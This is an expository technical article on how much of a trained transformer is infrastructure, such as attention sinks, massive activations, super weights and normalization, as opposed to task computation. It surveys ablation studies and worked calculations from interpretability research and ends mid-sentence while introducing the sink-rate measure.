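# How Much of a Trained Neural Network Is Infrastructure Rather Than Task Computation

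## The parts of a transformer and what counts as infrastructure

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Some of this computation depends on the content of the text and changes the prediction. Some of it is upkeep, such as moving numbers from one place to another, keeping their size within bounds, or letting a component add nothing. Estimates of how much of a trained network is upkeep range from a few percent to most of it, partly because researchers measure different things under similar names. The answer affects which parts are worth examining when people monitor a model by reading its internal numbers or inspect its weights before release.

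### From text to prediction

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

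An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and heads are the only parts that carry anything from one token position to another. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

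$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V\,W_O$$

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the weights always sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. Trained models commonly put the surplus attention on an attention sink, which is a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

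The MLP handles each position separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the older design as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

One neuron is one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ together with the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. It takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, puts the sum through the function σ, and adds its output column to the residual stream, scaled by the result. With the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(0, z), a neuron whose sum is negative adds exactly nothing. Llama models use SwiGLU instead, which gives each neuron two input rows:

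$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate row controls how much of the up row's value gets through. SiLU gets very close to zero for strongly negative inputs without reaching it. Unlike in a ReLU model, whether a SwiGLU neuron counts as "silent" therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

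Before each block, a normalization step rescales the vector. The two common versions are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and d is the length of the vector. In practice a learned gain then multiplies each entry, but as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, one can absorb the gain of an RMSNorm into the weight matrix that follows. What remains is pure rescaling. After the last layer comes one more normalization and then an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

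A parameter is a learned number in these matrices, biases and gains. Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers a model computes from its input, so they change when the input does. Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one that gives ten tokens equal probability.

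### What the terms cover

Task computation is work whose result depends on the input's content and changes the model's prediction. Infrastructure is work that lets other parts function but does not compute the answer. Routing moves information between token positions or determines which part acts. A no-op default lets a part leave the residual stream almost unchanged by producing an output very close to zero. Normalization keeps the numbers at a scale the next block can use.

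An unused part, such as a dead neuron, which never activates on a large and varied test corpus, is idle capacity rather than infrastructure because it supports nothing. A redundant part does task computation that other parts can also do. Redundancy is hard to identify in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found many GPT-2 neurons that fire for the same word, but very few with nearly identical weights. They suspect the apparent duplicates differ on rarer inputs, or that several noisy detectors together give a better estimate than one. If so, deleting an apparent duplicate would slightly reduce accuracy on inputs that few people would think to test.

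Some parts are hard to classify as either infrastructure or task computation. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on any token's logit. Its output increases the denominator of the final LayerNorm, which moves all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident while barely changing the ranking of tokens. The neuron works entirely through normalization, but it still changes the predicted probabilities.

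### Is moving information a kind of computing?

The largest dispute is over routing. Elhage and colleagues treat moving information as the fundamental action of an attention head, which separates mathematically into two parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and in what form. On this view, one could simply classify the query and key matrices as infrastructure.

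Sometimes choosing which position to attend to is how the model chooses its answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) revisits an earlier Anthropic method that traced a model's reasoning with its attention patterns held fixed. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question on the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The old method traced the answer "B" back to the token "B", which is correct but doesn't explain why the model chose that option. The new method showed that certain heads attended to option B over the others because their keys picked up a "correct answer" feature on it. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing the feature on B and adding it to A or C.

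A defender of the infrastructure view can reply that some earlier part must have worked out which answer was correct, and that the head only fetched it. That reply is less convincing for another of their cases, in which the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" and answers "grand". The step from *small* to *large* runs through a limited set of attention heads, and these heads change the information they carry. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to offer synonyms of "small".

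In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer normally, a second with its query and key matrices frozen at their random starting values, and a third, named MixiT, whose attention weights were random and did not depend on the input. On a retrieval task, where the model must find the value paired with a given key, accuracy was 100% for the normal model, 97% with frozen queries and keys, and 11% for MixiT. Log perplexity on Wikipedia text was 2.78, 3.07 and 3.73, respectively. They call the frozen model competitive, which is fair on their other corpus, where its log perplexity was 3.16 against the normal model's 3.05. On Wikipedia text, however, the gap of 0.29 in natural logs means about a third more perplexity. On sentiment classification and ten-digit addition, MixiT did as well as the normal model or slightly better.

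So some tasks need only that information gets mixed, while others need the mixing to depend on content. The results with frozen matrices also do not show that learned routing is dispensable, because everything feeding into those matrices was still trainable and could learn to produce vectors that random queries and keys would route usefully.

Routing seems best classified by what drives it. A head that copies from the previous token, whatever that token is, is infrastructure by any definition. A head that picks out the correct option among three is doing task computation, and calling it infrastructure because it moves information would hide the selection it makes. Many published counts do not make this distinction.

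### Switching a part off

Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablation, which means replacing its output with something else and seeing how the predictions change. Zero ablation substitutes zero. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation substitutes its output on another, randomly chosen input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and is not guaranteed to be neutral.

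Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's output can damage a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the output carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows what the part was for. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that hurts performance least. Zeros, means and resampled values carry no less information about the input than this constant does, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

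They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as Mary hands something to someone. The model should continue with "John". For the median head or MLP block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So about nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero instead of the best constant.

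Replacing activations with zero can do less damage than other replacements, though. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the individual numbers inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. Replacing the numbers with their means lowered next-token accuracy from 60% to 50%, and replacing them with zeros lowered it to 48%. Using values from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. Most of those numbers are close to zero anyway, which would explain why zeros reduced accuracy less.

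*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablations on a common scale, based on one neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart. Keeping the neuron at its original value is a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint between the two values is a dose of 0, and setting it to its value on the opposite statement is a dose of −1. The doses given by zero and mean ablation depend on the data and differ from prompt to prompt, so two neurons that have both been set to zero may have received quite different doses.

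### Two measures of damage that disagree

Researchers mostly report damage as a rise in perplexity or a fall in benchmark accuracy, but one can change without the other. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives the right token, while multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether the right option ranks above the others. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and an ablation halves both, perplexity on that token doubles but accuracy doesn't change. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between the two measures in compressed models ranged from 0.77 on the HellaSwag benchmark to 0.20 on BoolQ.

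Perplexity can also improve while task accuracy falls. In one run of *CompressionBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that compress language models, perplexity improved but accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped from 88% to 72%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. When the model generates its own text, each choice affects the next, so small errors can build up. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a related failure in heavily pruned models (those with many weights deleted), which often still pick the right answer from a list but cannot produce it when asked the question directly.

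An average score can hide large losses on particular tasks. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports that one pruning method preserved much of a model's skill at classifying financial text but destroyed most of its ability to answer numerical questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that accuracy can stay the same even when a compressed model's answers change, because it may get some questions newly wrong and a similar number newly right. The paper recommends counting these flips and also measuring KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. However, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that, across 802 altered models, the same divergence meant fewer changed decisions on maths problems than on ordinary text. A claim that some part is harmless to remove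 should therefore state how harm was measured.

### Infrastructure is not the same as removable

A part counts as infrastructure if its output doesn't depend on the content of the input, which is a separate question from whether removing it does harm. All four combinations occur, so some infrastructure is not safe to delete, and some parts that respond to content are.

Some components depend on the content of the input and are harmful to remove. Ahmad and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge statements true or false. When they gave one neuron in layer 18 the value it takes on the opposite statement, the model's margin in favour of the right verdict fell from 7.78 to 3.67, or 53%. This swap adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so deleting the neuron would presumably reduce the margin less.

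Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, and they barely vary with the input. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity went to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their average values left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. Massive activations are therefore a pure form of infrastructure, nearly constant but necessary for the model to work. Mean ablation cannot detect that the model needs them, because it leaves their constant contribution in place.

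A constant activation can be essential in one model and harmless to remove in another. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set massive activations to zero in many models. LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 7.26 to more than 18,000, while OPT-6.7B's stayed at 10.99. They found no clear way to tell the two kinds of model apart in advance.

Some parts depend on content but are harmless to remove. GPT-2 small has eight documented "backup" heads for the Mary-and-John task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that these redundant heads look unimportant when removed one at a time. Ranking heads by the damage each removal causes identifies the backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grows once the three main heads are gone raises the score to 0.94. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such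 heads are spares. In their tests on the same task, seven of the ten heads they could reach were already opposing the main signal and opposed it less when it weakened.

### Where the parameters are

The unit of counting is another source of confusion. Take Llama-3.1-8B as an example. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries, 14,336 neurons per MLP, 32 heads per layer and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each group of four heads shares keys and values, so each layer has eight sets of them. Each layer's MLP has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336. The query and output matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, and the key and value matrices are 4,096 × 1,024. The embedding and unembedding tables are separate, at 128,256 × 4,096 each, and there are 65 normalization steps with 4,096 gains each.

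| Part of Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | 5,637,144,576 | 70.2% |
| Attention: queries and keys | 671,088,640 | 8.4% |
| Attention: values and outputs | 671,088,640 | 8.4% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 1,050,673,152 | 13.1% |
| Normalization gains | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Total | 8,030,261,248 | 100% |

The total matches the 8.03 billion parameters that NVIDIA lists for the model. Attention accounts for 16.7% of them, and exactly half of that is the query and key matrices, so the dispute over whether routing is infrastructure affects how about 8% of the model's parameters are classified. The choice of unit affects the result even more. The model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. If every head did nothing, 100% of heads would be idle, but only 17% of parameters.

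A component's share of the parameters doesn't measure its influence. The layer-18 neuron that accounts for half of the true-or-false margin in Llama-3-8B, which has the same layout, has 12,288 parameters, about 0.00015% of the total. Normalization has almost none of the parameters, but the model computes every update to the residual stream from a vector that normalization has rescaled. The input embedding table makes up 6.5% of the model, but any given token uses only one row of it.

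## Why attention needs a way to do nothing, and how trained models build one

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so when the head has nothing useful to add, it can leave the residual stream nearly unchanged only if its weighted average of value vectors is close to zero. Putting nearly all the attention on one token whose value vector is close to zero is simpler than spreading it over tokens whose values cancel, because the values change with every text and the head would need a new cancellation each time.

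### How small the value has to be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derived a limit on the length of that token's value vector. Suppose a head gives the sink token at least 1 − ε of its attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

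The head's output is the sink's weighted value plus the contributions of all the other tokens. The other tokens receive at most ε of the attention, so their total contribution is a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution is therefore no longer than $\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}$, because the other tokens could not cancel enough of a longer vector to bring the output's length down to $\delta$. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − ε, gives the bound on the length of the sink's value vector.

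If a head's longest value vector has length 10 and its output must stay below 0.1 in length, a sink that gets 99% of the attention can have a value vector at most 0.20 long, or 2% of the longest. The limit rises to 1.2 at 90% attention and 4.4 at 70%. At 50% it is 10.2, which is no constraint because no value vector is longer than 10. Researchers who count sinks often use a threshold of 30% average attention, which a head can meet while still writing a large update.

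Fesser and colleagues checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens the correct update was zero, and for the others the head had to cancel the token's own vector. Position 0 held an extra token that had no task. The trained head gave this extra token 99.29% of its attention when the correct update was zero and 1.22% otherwise. After the output matrix, the extra token's value had a length of 0.063, while ordinary values averaged 7.872, about 125 times as long. The extra token's value is near the theoretical limit, which is about 0.056 for a head with exactly zero output if the averages are treated as maxima.

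With the attention weights held fixed, replacing the value at position 0 with zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.50. Blocking attention to position 0 raised the error to 0.14, because the head then averaged ordinary values. The head's attention to the sink could therefore produce a large update, and the head's output was small only because the value at the sink was so small.

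### A task that requires a sink

The bound applies to heads that already concentrate their attention on one token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task that forces them to. Each sequence starts with a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. One later token, at a random position, carries a trigger mark, and the rest carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. It must output zero everywhere else.

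Ran-Milo proved that a single softmax attention layer needs a sink to do this. For any small ε and δ, a layer with low enough error must give BOS at least 1 − ε of its attention at every non-trigger position, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the layer gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Other tokens can't be relied on to cancel its contribution, because the layer must also output zero on shorter sequences, which have few other tokens. The value matrix must therefore map that token to nearly zero. But the trigger position uses the same value matrix. If two sequences each consist of BOS, one such token and the trigger, and their middle tokens differ in one coordinate, the correct averages differ by half that amount. The layer's outputs can differ noticeably only along the trigger's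 own value vector, so the layer gets the average wrong for at least some coordinates.

The result depends on the attention weights having to sum to one. Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that passes each attention score through a ReLU and divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS, so all its weights can be zero at once. This layer solves the task with zero error and gives BOS no attention at any non-trigger position. In experiments on the task, trained softmax models developed strong sinks, while trained ReLU models developed none.

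The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that some layer gives BOS nearly all the attention at some non-trigger position. It also concerns stacks of attention layers without MLPs or residual connections, so it does not directly cover language models. Still, some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B that has varied attention patterns on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

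### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why it could help a whole network to have many silent heads. Every attention block adds a blend of earlier tokens' values to each token. Over dozens of layers this can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses the differences between them, which they call over-mixing. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i*'s initial vector changes token *j*'s vector after *L* layers, and prove that

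$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here *C* limits how much any single layer can magnify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention between two positions, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the two positions are the same. The sum covers every path from token *i* to token *j* through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the $\bar\alpha$ values along it. Suppose every head moves 90% of its attention to a sink and scales down its attention to all other tokens in proportion. Each step between two ordinary tokens then has a tenth of its former weight, and a path with three such steps has a thousandth.

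This is only an upper limit, so lowering it does not prove that the actual influence fell. The derivation also ignores how a change in the input alters the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 7B, an open Google model, by changing one word in a text (such as "greatest" to "best") and measuring how much every token's vector moved in each layer. When they removed the BOS token, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. Some of that effect may have a different cause, because Gemma was presumably trained on few texts without BOS, and removing it could disrupt the model in other ways, much as zero ablation does.

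The over-mixing account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report evidence for both. Results from Sun and colleagues' 2026 study of spikes and sinks fit the second prediction less well. When they trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the maximum text length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of sink heads only from 42% to 46%. Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss cut the share to 13%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words by drawing attention away from distant ones. This also reduces mixing, but if preventing over-mixing were the main purpose of sinks, one would expect a model trained only on long contexts to need them the most.

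Barbero and colleagues also examined a single head in Gemma's first layer. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to BOS. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, BOS has the shortest and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

### How a model builds the sink

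For this to work across a network, many heads must detect the same token, whatever the text. Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks, the main steps run from block 4 (the second layer's MLP) to block 62 (the second-to-last layer's MLP).

The process starts at the first position. No token comes before it, so the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of one in every head. The attention block then only multiplies the token's normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every prompt, which pushes nearly all first tokens in a similar direction. When Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, more than 98% of the items in each model developed massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed in training.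 Periods and newlines can develop massive activations later in a text, because early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

An early MLP block then greatly amplifies the first token. Some of its SwiGLU neurons have gate and up rows that point in nearly the same direction, and for this token the SiLU function leaves its input almost unchanged. Each of these neurons therefore multiplies two nearly proportional numbers, which amounts to squaring. The block's output in an affected coordinate *k* is approximately

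$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, *s* is a direction of length one that the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights. A normalized vector with 4,096 entries has length 64. If its cosine similarity with *s* is 0.9, the squared term is about 3,300. If the similarity is 0.05, the term is about 10. An 18-fold difference in alignment thus becomes a 324-fold difference in output. Since the affected coordinates share the direction *s*, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

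These spikes stay almost unchanged in the residual stream through the middle of the network because the values that later blocks add to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

When RMSNorm rescales this token's vector, it shrinks everything except the spikes to nearly zero. Suppose two of 4,096 entries equal 1,000 and the others are about 1. RMSNorm turns the large entries into about 45 and the others into about 0.045. Without the spikes, the other entries would have stayed near 1. Those entries held most of what distinguished the token, so different spike tokens end up with almost the same normalized vector, and therefore almost the same key in any given head.

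A head can then become a sink head by learning queries that match this key better than they match other keys. If the other scores in a 1,000-token text are all equal, the sink's score must exceed them by about 11.5 to get 99% of the attention. The sink's value is also easy to make small, because the value matrix only has to map one nearly constant vector close to zero. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write the spikes again with the opposite sign, which returns the token's vector to an ordinary size.

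The first token does not have to be a special symbol. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated BOS token, and found that the massive activation appears at one layer, where the RMSNorm gains and the MLP weights both favour the first token. After that layer, the first token's vector is nearly the same for different inputs and hardly changes from layer to layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts, very few experts produce the massive activation. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces it in Qwen3-30B-A3B to three experts in successive early layers. Removing the experts in one layer eliminates their contribution to the activation.

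A massive activation is a common way to build a sink, but not the only one. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether the sink depends on it. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's MLP writes to BOS. BOS's vector was then at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, and the share of heads with a sink in the affected layers fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M, a smaller open model, removing the massive activations did not remove the sinks. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with other kinds of normalization can also have sinks without large spikes.

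In Pythia 410M, the massive activations and sinks appeared very early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information in the early layers, use sinks to limit mixing in the middle layers, and refine their predictions in the last layers. They also show that the middle layers' representations look compressed, with most of the variation along a single direction, and prove that a massive activation must produce this effect. For example, if the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others, at least 91% of the sum of squared entries lies along one direction, however varied the other tokens are. A measurement that includes the first token can therefore make the rest of the text look much more compressed than it is.

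### A single weight that can disable a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that this machinery can depend on a single parameter. When they set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion parameters to zero, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without that single weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

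They call such a parameter a super weight. It sits in the output matrix of an early MLP block, where it multiplies an already large neuron activation and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream. Removing it reduced the massive activation there by 75%. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and the most in any model was six. Fine-tuning for chat did not change their positions.

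To check how much of the damage came from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, which may account for some of the rest. The recovered accuracy depended on a nearly constant signal, and much of the weight's importance therefore comes from its role as infrastructure.

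Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, they deleted the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because searching by size may have missed super weights in those five models. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and they found that the super weight in Llama-7B was not the largest weight.

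The positions seem to be a stable property of a model. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried. When they trained only the super weights and the weights closest to them in size, the model's accuracy on a science quiz fell to chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran that comparison only once. The rest of the network seems to depend on the super weights and those closest in size staying near their current values.

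Other work has found similar weak points. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, altering a very small set of neurons abruptly damaged every ability tested. Most of the critical neurons were in the outer layers and in the MLP output matrices. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One coordinate of its residual stream has an extreme value at every position, and removing it makes the model repeat itself endlessly. Removing the largest coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on maths problems, perhaps because no single coordinate dominates there.

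### Neurons that switch heads off

A sink gives heads somewhere to send unused attention, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that help determine when heads use it. They scored each neuron-head pair by how strongly the neuron's output would push the head's queries towards the key of BOS. A positive score means that the neuron, when active, should increase the head's attention to BOS and reduce the head's output.

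They tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 by removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. As predicted, the head's attention to BOS fell and its output grew. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off, but do not estimate how many such neurons a model has.

The switch works because BOS contributes little. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the output from BOS is 19.4 times smaller than the average output from other tokens. A head that gives BOS all its attention therefore writes about 5% of a normal update, but the same vector each time. If BOS gets 95% of the attention and ordinary tokens share the rest, the output is at most about a tenth of its usual size. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models, where BOS has a very small value vector and heads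 that attend to it write much smaller updates than others.

The near-zero value at BOS is infrastructure because it is the same in every text, but whether a head uses it can depend on the content. The apostrophe head is inactive most of the time because it responds to a specific feature of the text, and a head that is inactive on one input may do task computation on the next. Counting how often a head attends to the sink therefore measures how often the head is inactive, but doesn't establish whether the model could perform as well without it.

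### Sinks that send information

Some researchers think sinks do more than absorb attention. If the sink's value is not close to zero, every token that attends to it receives a similar update, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. The attention pattern can look the same as a no-op sink's, with nearly all tokens attending to one position.

Fesser and colleagues built a second toy task to show the difference. A two-layer transformer received 32 random vectors and had to pick the one that pointed furthest in a certain direction, rotate it, and add the result to every token. The second layer gave the chosen token 97% of its attention. In a similar model, the chosen tokens' value vectors were about as long as those of other tokens. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the chosen token's value in the second layer with one from another sequence, the error measured against the other sequence's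 correct answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same replacement in the first layer reduced the error only to 1.87, even though that layer gave the chosen token 93% of its attention, so the attention patterns alone would not have shown which layer carried the information.

Fesser and colleagues then looked for both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They measured the length of the sink's value relative to other values and the stable rank of the head's output, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A stable rank of 1 means that every token gets a multiple of the same vector. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth of the normal length. A second group, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length,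 and the output of their heads had a stable rank near 1.

Interventions confirmed that the two groups work differently. For the sinks with short values, setting the value to zero changed the model's final patch representations very little, while replacing it with an ordinary value changed them much more. For the sinks with normal-length values, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with a sink value from another image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller one. Most of what these sinks added was therefore the same for every image. By the definition used here, they are mostly infrastructure too, because the rest of the network relies on this constant.

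Sinks in language models have less opportunity to broadcast information about their input than sinks in vision transformers. In a left-to-right language model, the first token cannot attend to any later token. If it is always BOS, its value is the same in every prompt, so it can only send a constant. A sink at a later period or newline could pass on information from the text before it. In vision transformers, every patch can attend to every other, so any patch can collect information about the whole image. Fesser and colleagues' results therefore do not indicate how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

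*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that sinks carry functional information in models that handle sound and video as well as text. It describes the sink's value as a shared bias added to every token's output. Removing the largest coordinate of the sink's key reduced attention to the sink and lowered scores on two benchmarks. But the same result would occur if the sink were a no-op, because heads that attend less to it must attend more to ordinary tokens. Replacing the sink's value with one from another input would be a better test, because it would change the information without changing the attention.

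### How many silent heads the theory requires

Ran-Milo's theorem shows that some tasks force a softmax model to form a sink, but it doesn't require many sinks. For a model with several layers, it guarantees near-total attention to BOS only at one or more positions in at least one layer. Even if the theorem applied to a full language model, one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B could satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't show how often ordinary text involves such tasks.

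The other results do not give a number either. The bound on the sink's value applies to a head that is already silent and gives most of its attention to one token, and it does not predict how many heads will be like that. The over-mixing bound suggests that larger models should have stronger sinks, but a network could limit mixing with a few very quiet heads or with many partly quiet ones.

The share of heads that use a sink to do nothing depends heavily on how the model was trained. When Sun and colleagues changed only the learning rate of their 7-billion-parameter model, the share ranged from 19% to 52%. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised it from 46% to 63%. The models with the most sinks tended to have lower perplexity, but the relationship is loose, since two models with equal perplexity had sink shares of 46% and 13%. Softmax attention needs some way to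 do nothing, but models with a built-in gate that can turn each head off have very few sinks.

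## Counting heads by where their attention goes

The easiest way to estimate how many heads do nothing is to run a model on ordinary text and record where each head's attention goes. This needs no ablation or retraining, so researchers have done it for models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their estimates range from almost none of the heads to 99% of them, and much of that variation comes from differences in how they count.

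### The sink rate

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure. For each head, they average the attention that all *T* tokens of a text give to the first token. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold ε:

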